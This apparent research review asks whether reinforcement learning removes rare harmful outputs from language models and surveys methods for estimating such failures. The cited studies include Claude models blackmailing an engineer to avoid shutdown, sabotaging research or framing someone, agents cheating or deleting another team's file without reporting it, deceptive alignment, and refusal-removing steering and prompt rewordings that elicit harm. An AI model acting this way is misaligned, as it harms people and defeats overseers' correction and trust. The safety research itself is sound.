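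Before training, the researchers used the original model to calculate how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched and won, and this number predicted which runs would learn. A run had a 10% chance of learning most of the rules with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. None of 90 runs learned the switch when the games showed it in at most one decision in 232. But with four to eight times as many attempts at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted.

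The number of groups containing the switch predicted learning better than the number of attempts containing it. With the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs learned when groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when groups had 256. With groups of 256, the same budget covered only 400 problems, of which about 20 had a changed lock, so a run could learn the switch from at most about 20 groups. The choice of count matters less for very rare events, because nearly every group that contains one contains exactly one.

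The threshold of 35 is specific to these games. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled it, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The count remained the best predictor in all 13 training set-ups, with models from 1.3 to 85 million parameters.

### From rare successes to rare failures

The transfer between rules should carry over to failures, because the first-order formula is the same for rewards and penalties. If several harmful behaviours depend on one mechanism, a penalty on any of them weakens the others. The run with the 93-point rise contains an example. Persisting with the key was a mistake on that rule, and the model went from choosing the key over the other tool at least 93% of the time to at most 7%, although training never sampled the better choice there. But the model made that mistake nearly every time, which is very different from a failure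 that occurs once in a million rollouts. Reducing a mistake to 1% would be a great success in the games, but a harmful behaviour that remained at even that rate would be disastrous in deployment.

The threshold does not carry over to suppression. Rewards make successes more frequent, which gives the model more successes to learn from. In one test, the chance of a winning switch grew sixfold within 100 steps on problems that the model practised eight times. Suppression does not build on itself in this way, because penalties make failures rarer, so 35 sampled failures would not make a run remove a harmful behaviour everywhere. Rewarding a better behaviour in its place might do so. For example, if a model learns to run the tests before reporting on them, this habit can spread as the switch did and displace both rare and common false reports.

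The 90 runs that never learned the switch are more relevant to rare failures. In these runs, training reduced the small probability that the original models gave to the alternative tool by between a quarter and a half. At the rarest level, the switch would have occurred a few times at most in 102,400 attempts, so the decline there came almost entirely from rewards for other actions. Unsampled behaviour therefore became less likely, but by much less than tenfold.

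The switch was the right choice after two failures, but it was rare, so training had hardly any examples to show its value. Rewards for using the key, which usually works, therefore made the switch even rarer. The same spillover would also make a rare harmful action less likely, but only because the action was already unlikely, regardless of its harm.

### What one sampled failure does to its neighbours

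Penalising one output changes the probabilities of others, even unrelated ones, because the probabilities must sum to one. Ren and Danica Sutherland found that most of the lost probability often goes to the most likely alternative, while the other alternatives lose probability too. Ren calls this the *squeezing effect* and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent, meaning updates that increase the loss on unwanted outputs. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), the effect arises when the penalised output is an "easy negative", one that the model was already unlikely to produce, as is the case for any rare harmful output.

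YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derived a formula for a single token. If training samples token $s$ and gives it advantage $A$, the probability of any other token $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta p_i = \eta\, A\, p_i\,\big(C - p_s - p_i\big), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The quantity $C$ is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when many tokens share it. A penalty makes $A$ negative, so it lowers the probability of every other token $i$ for which $p_s + p_i < C$.

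The table applies this to a choice among four tokens. During training, the model samples the token with a probability of 0.9%, and that token receives an advantage of −1. The same calculation gives the sampled token's own change.

| Token | Probability before | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, likeliest | 90% | +0.09$\eta$ |
| Acceptable, less likely | 9% | −0.72$\eta$ |
| Harmful, sampled | 0.9% | −1.80$\eta$ |
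| Harmful, not sampled | 0.1% | −0.81$\eta$ |

The log-probability of the unsampled harmful token falls 0.45 times as far as that of the sampled one. If that ratio held throughout training, a tenfold drop in the sampled token's probability would come with a 2.8-fold drop in the unsampled token's. The acceptable 9% token falls almost as far, so this drop does not show that the model has generalised from one harmful token to another. The effect is also limited to tokens that compete at the same position. A harmful answer that starts with the most likely token and becomes harmful later gets slightly more probable, unless the penalty also affects its later tokens. The effect reverses where many tokens are about equally likely. With 100 equally likely tokens, a penalty on one slightly raises the probability of all the others.

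YSS and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for a whole run using only the penalties on relatively unlikely tokens. Reward often rose at first, but the model eventually collapsed into confident, repetitive or generic text. Rare harms would presumably have become rarer during such a collapse, along with most useful answers. The risk of collapse is probably greater for methods that deliberately sample failures and penalise them at full strength, because ordinary training seldom samples very unlikely outputs and so seldom penalises them.

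Their remedy is to update only on rollouts that do better than average, with no penalties for the rest. This made training more stable and matched or improved accuracy, but it would be a poor way to remove a rare failure. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected push in the one-parameter policy shrinks from about $p$ to about $p^2$. The failure probability therefore falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and each further tenfold drop takes 100 times as many steps as the last, compared with ten times as many with penalties.

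### Whether the squeeze lasts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that the squeezing account describes a single update, or training with penalties alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards and penalties act together and the policy keeps changing. To see what penalties do over a whole run, they took answers from the fully trained model and measured, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the reward part and the penalty part of the update each made those answers more or less likely.

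When training used only penalties, they steadily moved the model towards its final answers, as the squeezing account suggests. Under PPO and GRPO, rewards moved the model towards its final answers, and penalties moved it away by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues conclude that penalties in this setting mainly help the model keep trying alternatives. If so, the small declines that a squeeze causes in unsampled outputs may not add up over a run.

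This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating the table above, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues tracked the likelihood of the model's preferred answers, not its very unlikely ones. In the puzzle world, where an unlikely action was tracked over whole runs, its likelihood fell modestly. That fits an effect that partly cancels, but the models were tiny, and the rewards for the key may have caused the decline without any squeeze.

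Wang and colleagues also tried to encourage exploration by strengthening the penalties in GRPO as more groups became entirely successful, and task performance improved. The same schedule would give sampled failures more weight late in training, when they are rarest, but it would still depend on sampling them.

### Large gradients and clipping

Unlikely tokens have an outsized influence on updates. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a given advantage, the size of a single token's gradient is bounded above and below by multiples of $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. A token with a 0.1% probability therefore has a gradient roughly ten times as large as one with a 90% probability. But $1-\pi$ never exceeds 1, so a one-in-a-million token has hardly more influence per sample than a one-in-a-hundred token.

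In an experiment on logic puzzles, Yang, Luo and their co-authors applied only the updates from tokens with a probability below 25%. This changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens more than updating those tokens directly did. Spillover between tokens is therefore large, but much of it is in the wrong direction. In ordinary training, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with a probability above 75% became more likely after an update. The researchers got better results by reducing the weight of unlikely tokens, which would also weaken the penalty on a rare harmful token.

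*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends giving more weight to unlikely tokens. It found that these tokens supply most of the total gradient, although the policy seldom samples them. The model learned much less mathematics when its rollouts excluded the least likely tokens, those making up the last 5% of probability. Such a filter would also prevent training from sampling any harmful behaviour that depends on one of those tokens. If the developer then released the model without the filter, the behaviour could appear for the first time in use.

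Part of the disagreement over unlikely tokens may come from how often training reuses each batch of rollouts, which become stale as the policy changes. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) showed that the probabilities of unlikely tokens change proportionally more between steps, so *clipping*, which limits step size, removes their updates more often. Unlikely tokens dominate the update when rollouts are fresh, but clipping removes so many of them when rollouts are stale that likelier tokens dominate instead. This explains why two earlier studies, which used 2 and 16 updates per batch, reached opposite conclusions about which tokens to emphasise.

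For a sampled failure, clipping usually ends the penalty once the harmful token's probability has fallen by about 20% since sampling. If a harmful output depends on one such token, making it ten times less likely takes roughly ten batches that contain it, however strong the penalty. With the small steps assumed in the earlier tables, each failure lowered the probability by only 1.6%, so this limit would rarely matter. More seriously, updates from other rollouts can push the token past the limit first, and then its own penalty has no effect.

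Tighter clipping is not necessarily safer. When YSS and colleagues tightened the limit on penalties in one experiment, the model's choices became more random and training collapsed. They attribute this to the loss of penalties on unlikely tokens. Their explanation suggests that those penalties normally suppress many unlikely continuations, including some that training has not sampled in that context.

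### Evidence from alignment training

Token-level calculations cannot show whether a model has a general tendency that penalties could weaken. Experiments on alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, test this more directly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined misbehaviour by Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, where some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

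But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The transfer factor $k$ was thus high between the training dilemmas and the test, but close to zero between those dilemmas and the audits.

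Other training carried over much better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it gave better results in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not address blackmail.

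Most of this was supervised training on good examples, so it supports the idea of a general disposition better than the idea that penalties create one. One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model on harmful requests in ordinary chats. The researchers then added descriptions of software tools to some chats and made the instructions more varied. The tools were useless for the requests, but with these changes the model improved faster on the dilemmas, in which an AI agent acts on its own. More varied training situations thus helped with a failure that they did not contain.

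Earlier training also influences how far such lessons spread. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values after identical alignment training. The transfer factor between two failures therefore depends partly on the model, and a developer who measures it on one model cannot assume it holds for the next.

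*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which came from the same company seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training had narrow effects. However, penalising whatever failures turn up in rollouts is closer to that kind of training than to teaching principles.

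None of these results covers very rare failures. A fall from 22% to 1% is large, but a few hundred tests would reveal failures at either rate. A general disposition might reduce common and rare failures in the same proportion, or it might reduce failures in ordinary situations but not in the strangest ones.

### Behaviours that the reward leaves alone

The probability of an unsampled failure can change even if penalties do not spread to it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a good behaviour that did not affect the reward. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed, then used GRPO to reward only correct solutions. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds.

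The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The starting model had admitted 67.7%. Ten runs ended above that and ten below, so training did not consistently raise or lower the share. Even with the same seed and data, differences in how the hardware rounded its calculations made the share vary from 18.6% to 84.8%.

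The instability also affected behaviour other than admitting mistakes, unless earlier training had tied that behaviour to a clear cue. The model had learned to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when, and the phrase ended up in anywhere from none to 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

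A harmful output that training never samples resembles the phrase without a rule, because no reward or penalty applies to it directly. Feng and colleagues found that the log-odds of admitting a mistake fell by up to 1.8 and rose by up to 1.5. As a rough illustration, the same shifts would change the probability of a failure from one in a million to about one in 6 million or one in 225,000. Rare behaviours may drift more or less than this, since the study measured only common ones, but drift of this size would be about as large as the whole benefit of a moderate transfer factor.

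Feng and colleagues made the outcomes more consistent by penalising movement away from the starting model on failed but well-formed answers. This somewhat reduced the small models' puzzle-solving ability, while the 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more puzzles. Such a penalty is useful for preserving good behaviour. If the starting model already produces a rare harm, the penalty would reduce the risk of that harm becoming more frequent, but it would also limit any decrease.

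### The missing experiment

A direct test would need harmful outputs whose probabilities the researchers know in advance. They could plant several kinds in a model, at rates from one in 100 down to one in a million, by controlling how often each appears in the training text. At each rate, reinforcement learning would penalise at least one kind whenever it was sampled and leave at least one other unpenalised. The researchers would exclude any rollout containing an unpenalised kind from the updates, because scoring it as acceptable could reinforce that kind. After training, they would compare how much the probabilities of the penalised and unpenalised kinds had fallen.

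Some of the withheld failures should share an evident motive with the penalised ones, as a forged test report does with a false claim about tests. Others should share only their opening words, and some should share nothing. If only the related failures decline, a general disposition is the likely cause. If all unlikely outputs decline together, the squeezing effect is a better explanation, and equally rare harmless outputs planted for comparison should also decline.

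Researchers could measure the result without millions of rollouts. They know the planted texts, so they could compute the probability of each one by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, much as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did for rare actions. If the texts were in a simple artificial language with few ways to phrase the same thing, the model couldn't appear to have dropped a failure by rewording it.

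The experiment would also need control runs without any penalties on the planted failures, and many repetitions of each run. If a common failure fell tenfold and a withheld one threefold, researchers could not tell from a single run whether the penalties had caused the threefold drop, given the drift that Feng and colleagues saw. Planting the failures during pretraining would make them more like natural ones than adding them by fine-tuning afterwards, but it would limit the test to models small enough to train repeatedly from scratch.

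## How much rare harm is left after training, and whether sampling can find it

Researchers who test models without planted failures do not know the true failure probabilities and have to estimate them. The direct way is to give a model the same request thousands of times and count the harmful answers, which works for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. For rarer failures, researchers either make the failures more common and correct the estimate to account for this, or extrapolate from rates they can measure. All of these methods may miss failures behind a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

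### Harmful answers in safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, and contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safety training). For each request, they took the model's *greedy* answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and drew 10,000 random answers. They used a judge model to label each answer as harmful or not.

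| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One greedy answer per request would have made four of the five models look nearly safe. Small samples also gave a misleading ranking. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more of them.

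The judge's mistakes could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the model always refused. The Olmo-3-7B result limits how much these mistakes can explain, because random errors on one answer in 50,000 would produce its whole 17.9%. At that error rate, mistakes would explain at most 18 points of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the judge may misread one model's style of refusal more often than another's.

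A request that produces no harmful answers in 10,000 samples is not necessarily safe, because that result is consistent with a failure probability $p$ of up to about three in 10,000.

We would expect these results if training had relied on sampled failures. With $p$ at one in 10,000, a group of 64 rollouts has a 0.6% chance of containing a harmful answer, so training would rarely have penalised one. But the results do not show that a lack of sampled failures caused the remaining harm, because developers trained the five models on different data and by different methods, some of which do not involve reinforcement learning. Angell and colleagues also measured only the finished models, so their figures do not show how far training had reduced each probability, or whether it was still falling when training stopped.

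The wording of a request can matter more than the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without intending to trick the models, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each rewording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

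This suggests that rewording prompts during training could find some rare failures with far fewer rollouts. If the estimates are right, Llama-3.1-8B would take about 8 million rollouts on average to give one harmful answer to the original question. Cycling through the 25 rewordings would take about 90, even if only the worst one ever produced harm. Training would then penalise the failure on a reworded prompt, so the benefit depends on the penalty carrying over to the original. That seems more likely between two wordings of one question than between two kinds of harm, but Angell and colleagues did not test it.

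### Cheating by frontier agents

For the newest commercial models, the available rates mostly concern cheating, which is far more common than one in 10,000. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

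The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where agents sometimes searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) counts any action that breaks the rules or leaves the scope of the task as cheating. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

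Rarity is unlikely to explain failures this common. If an agent cheats in 4.1% of training rollouts, 28% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one example to penalise. More likely, the training reward failed to detect the cheating and so reinforced it, or the test scenarios differ from the training tasks.

These tests also provide little evidence about rarer misbehaviour. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so a one-in-10,000 behaviour has a 0.05% chance of appearing in those five runs. Developers' own before-and-after figures, such as those in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, can have the same limitation.

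### Counting failures with an altered model

Angell and colleagues estimated lower probabilities with importance sampling, using an altered version of each model as the proposal. They computed a *steering vector*, the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes makes it less likely to refuse.

The proposal can also blend its token probabilities with those of the original model, and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. Switching keeps the importance weights manageable in long answers, because only the tokens before the switch affect them. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

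With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with plain counts from 10,000. In tests for sycophancy and invented facts, the method needed 5% as many samples as plain counting. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no failure 95% of the time.

A saving of 10 to 20 times is modest compared with the 10,000-fold saving theoretically possible with a good proposal for a one-in-10,000 failure. The saving should grow as failures become rarer, but the comparison could not show this because it left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Even one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Much lower estimates, such as one in 200 billion for one of Phi-4's answers, cannot be checked against a reliable count. They may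 well be too low, since importance sampling usually underestimates $p$ when the proposal misses a kind of failure.

Developers could use such an estimator to track how the rate of rare failures changes during training. At 500 samples per request, they could test 20 checkpoints with the 10,000 samples that one plain count would use. If the signal fades as it does in the simple policies, $1/p$ should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If $p$ fell faster than that, it would suggest that penalties on other outputs also suppress the rare failures. The developers would have to refit the proposal as the model changed, and they would still miss any failures that the steering vector doesn't make more common.

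### Extrapolating from an altered model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also start from an altered model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They combined Qwen3-4B with a version that lacks the internal direction responsible for refusals. At each token, they mixed the two models' logits:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{altered}}.$$

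At $\alpha = 0$ the mixture is the altered model, which complies with most harmful requests, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in $\alpha$ once the rate is below 50%. They measured the rate at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, fitted a line, and extended it to $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the mixture complies 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 4% at $\alpha = 0.7$. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.1, so extrapolating to the original model gives 0.004%, or one in 25,000. This forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. If 100 rollouts at $\alpha = 0.7$ included six compliant answers instead of four, the same extrapolation would give one in 5,000.

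The line should be straight in the simplest case, where compliance depends on one choice between two tokens. Mixing the logits then makes the log-odds of the harmful token exactly linear in $\alpha$, and for a rare event the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. But a model may fail in several ways. Suppose the model in the example also gives a different kind of harmful answer with probability 0.1% at every $\alpha$, because that answer has nothing to do with refusals. Samples of 100 would usually miss it, and the forecast would be about 26 times too low.

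The thirtyfold saving comes from a ranking task. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times in a row. They tried to identify which prompts would produce a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, but this does not show how accurate the individual probabilities are. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but the version tested sampled directly from the altered model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to their proposal distribution.

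### Moving gradually towards a rare output

Both methods depend on an altered model that produces the failure more often. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using *transition path sampling*, a method from statistical physics. They studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is extremely hard to read.

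The method starts with one story and changes it repeatedly. Each step cuts the story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result under a rule that favours less readable text. Dorman and colleagues strengthened this bias in stages and then reweighted the samples to recover the original probabilities. The stories follow the same kind of distribution that the proposal in RePULSe learns to approximate.

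Dorman and colleagues compared path sampling with plain sampling, using about 400 million tokens for each. Plain sampling found few or no examples in the tails, while path sampling gave estimates for outputs that were orders of magnitude rarer. In the far tails, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

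The least readable stories were also unlike anything in the training data. Many repeated a fragment such as "ru" dozens of times, yet the model still gave this text a high probability. A search for long words and complicated sentences would have missed them.

Path sampling needs access only to the model's outputs, so outside researchers could in principle apply it to a commercial model. But like splitting, it needs a graded score. Where answers are classed only as harmful or harmless, Dorman and colleagues suggest building a graded substitute, for example from a reward model.

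### Forecasting the worst prompts

Estimating $p$ on known prompts does not show how bad the worst prompt in deployment will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from a small set of prompts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima.

They call the failure probability on a prompt its *elicitation probability*, and write $Q(n)$ for the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They then assume that

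$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

when $n$ is large, for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$. On a suitable scale this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend to larger values of $n$.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third, and it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in $n$. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a failure probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A model that never failed in a test of 1,000 prompts could therefore still fail fairly often on some prompts.

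Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical model. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

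Other targets were easier to predict. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, rather than only one exact sentence, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

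The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows three ways the forecast can go wrong. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test set to another, and the tail may be curved instead of straight. The most worrying error comes from kinds of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. The forecast then reflects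 only the ordinary prompts and is too low.

They found such underestimates on real prompts too. They took messages that people had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

### Training a model to be more predictable

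Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. In each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast from the test set and the highest risk scores in the simulated deployment. A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous on the test prompts, so they keep only the parts of the gradient that would lower a prompt's risk score.

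They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B in a game where the model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training that simply lowered the risk scores. In a simulated maze with rare traps, however, ordinary reward maximisation improved the forecast about as much as the new method did.

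On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

The password experiment also bears on whether the training signal has to fade. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability on new passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude, far more than penalising sampled failures could achieve. This was possible because a leak meant producing one known token, so Schwarzer and Niekum could compute its probability exactly, without waiting for a leak, and follow the gradient of a logarithmic score, $-\log(-\log p)$. In the one-parameter policy, the gradient of this score is about 0.07 when $p$ is one in a million, while the gradient of average reward is about one in a million.

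Few harms depend on a single known token. A model might also leak the password later in its answer, even if the first token doesn't reveal it. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer answers from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 answers, and the trained models leaked it in none. This is reassuring, but it shows only that each trained model's leak rate over whole answers was below about one in 2,700.

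The forecasts remain reliable only for the kinds of prompt included in training. Schwarzer and Niekum needed examples of the rare attacks, and risk scores for a whole simulated deployment, to train the model. Their method is most useful for making many later forecasts from small samples, and it does not protect against a trigger that nobody has imagined.

### The case for looking inside the model

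The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, wants a way to detect such failures without finding any input that causes them. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from the weaknesses of adversarial training, which can only penalise failures that somebody finds. Users may try things the testers did not, and attackers may search harder. A sufficiently capable AI system with harmful goals might also behave well whenever it suspected it was in training, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*.

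Such a system would probably still make mistakes. If it misjudged its situation once in a trillion inputs, testers would never see the resulting failure. The failure would still be much more likely than in a harmless system, which would have to produce a complicated catastrophe by accident. A rough estimate of the probability could therefore be enough to tell the two systems apart.

The Alignment Research Center proposes to derive the estimate from the network's internal structure. Suppose a separate network, the *catastrophe detector*, raises an alarm only when an output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If researchers found the internal feature behind each direction, and each feature was active on 1% of inputs, they could treat the features as independent and estimate the probability of an alarm as $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. No practical amount of sampling would be likely to produce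 such an event.

One way to automate this is to follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network:

1. Describe the inputs by a probability distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and covariance.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the activations after the first layer, and approximate them by a new Gaussian.
3. Repeat this for every layer, including those of the catastrophe detector.
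4. Read off the estimated probability of an alarm.

The testers would then look for a distribution of inputs with a high estimate, and training would adjust the model to lower that estimate. This would provide a gradient even if no failures were sampled. If training lowered the logarithm of the estimate, the gradient would not necessarily shrink as the failure became rarer.

The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer calculates the same property again and checks that the two results agree. The results always agree, but a method that treats each one as an independent coin flip would put the probability of agreement at 50%. The estimation problem is also computationally intractable in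 general, so any practical method has to aim for estimates that are good enough for the purpose.

### Experiments on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimates from internal activations with estimates from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton fed transformers with one, two and four layers random sequences of tokens, such as shuffled English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's most likely next token.

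Wu and Hilton first ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to establish the true probabilities. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling would miss even the most common of these tokens about half the time, and would find the rarest in only one attempt out of 15,000.

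Their two importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely. The first chose each input token independently, and the second changed one token at a time while taking the rest of the input into account. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

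The main alternative to looking for examples, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. The first part from any input can then be combined with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain six or seven examples of each, and combining them would give an estimate close to one in 100 million, even if no real sample had both.

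In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the logits was barely better than plain sampling. The paper acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the ones it tested.

Wu and Hilton still consider estimates based on a model's internal activations worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is hopeless, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial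 training on the examples the sampling finds, while training it to lower an activation-based estimate could reduce failures that no search has found.

The experiments are far from this goal. The models were tiny, the input tokens were independent of one another, and the rare event was a single token, which a simple filter could block. Wu and Hilton did not train any model to lower its estimates, so they did not test whether this would suppress a rare behaviour.

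### Doubts about internal estimates

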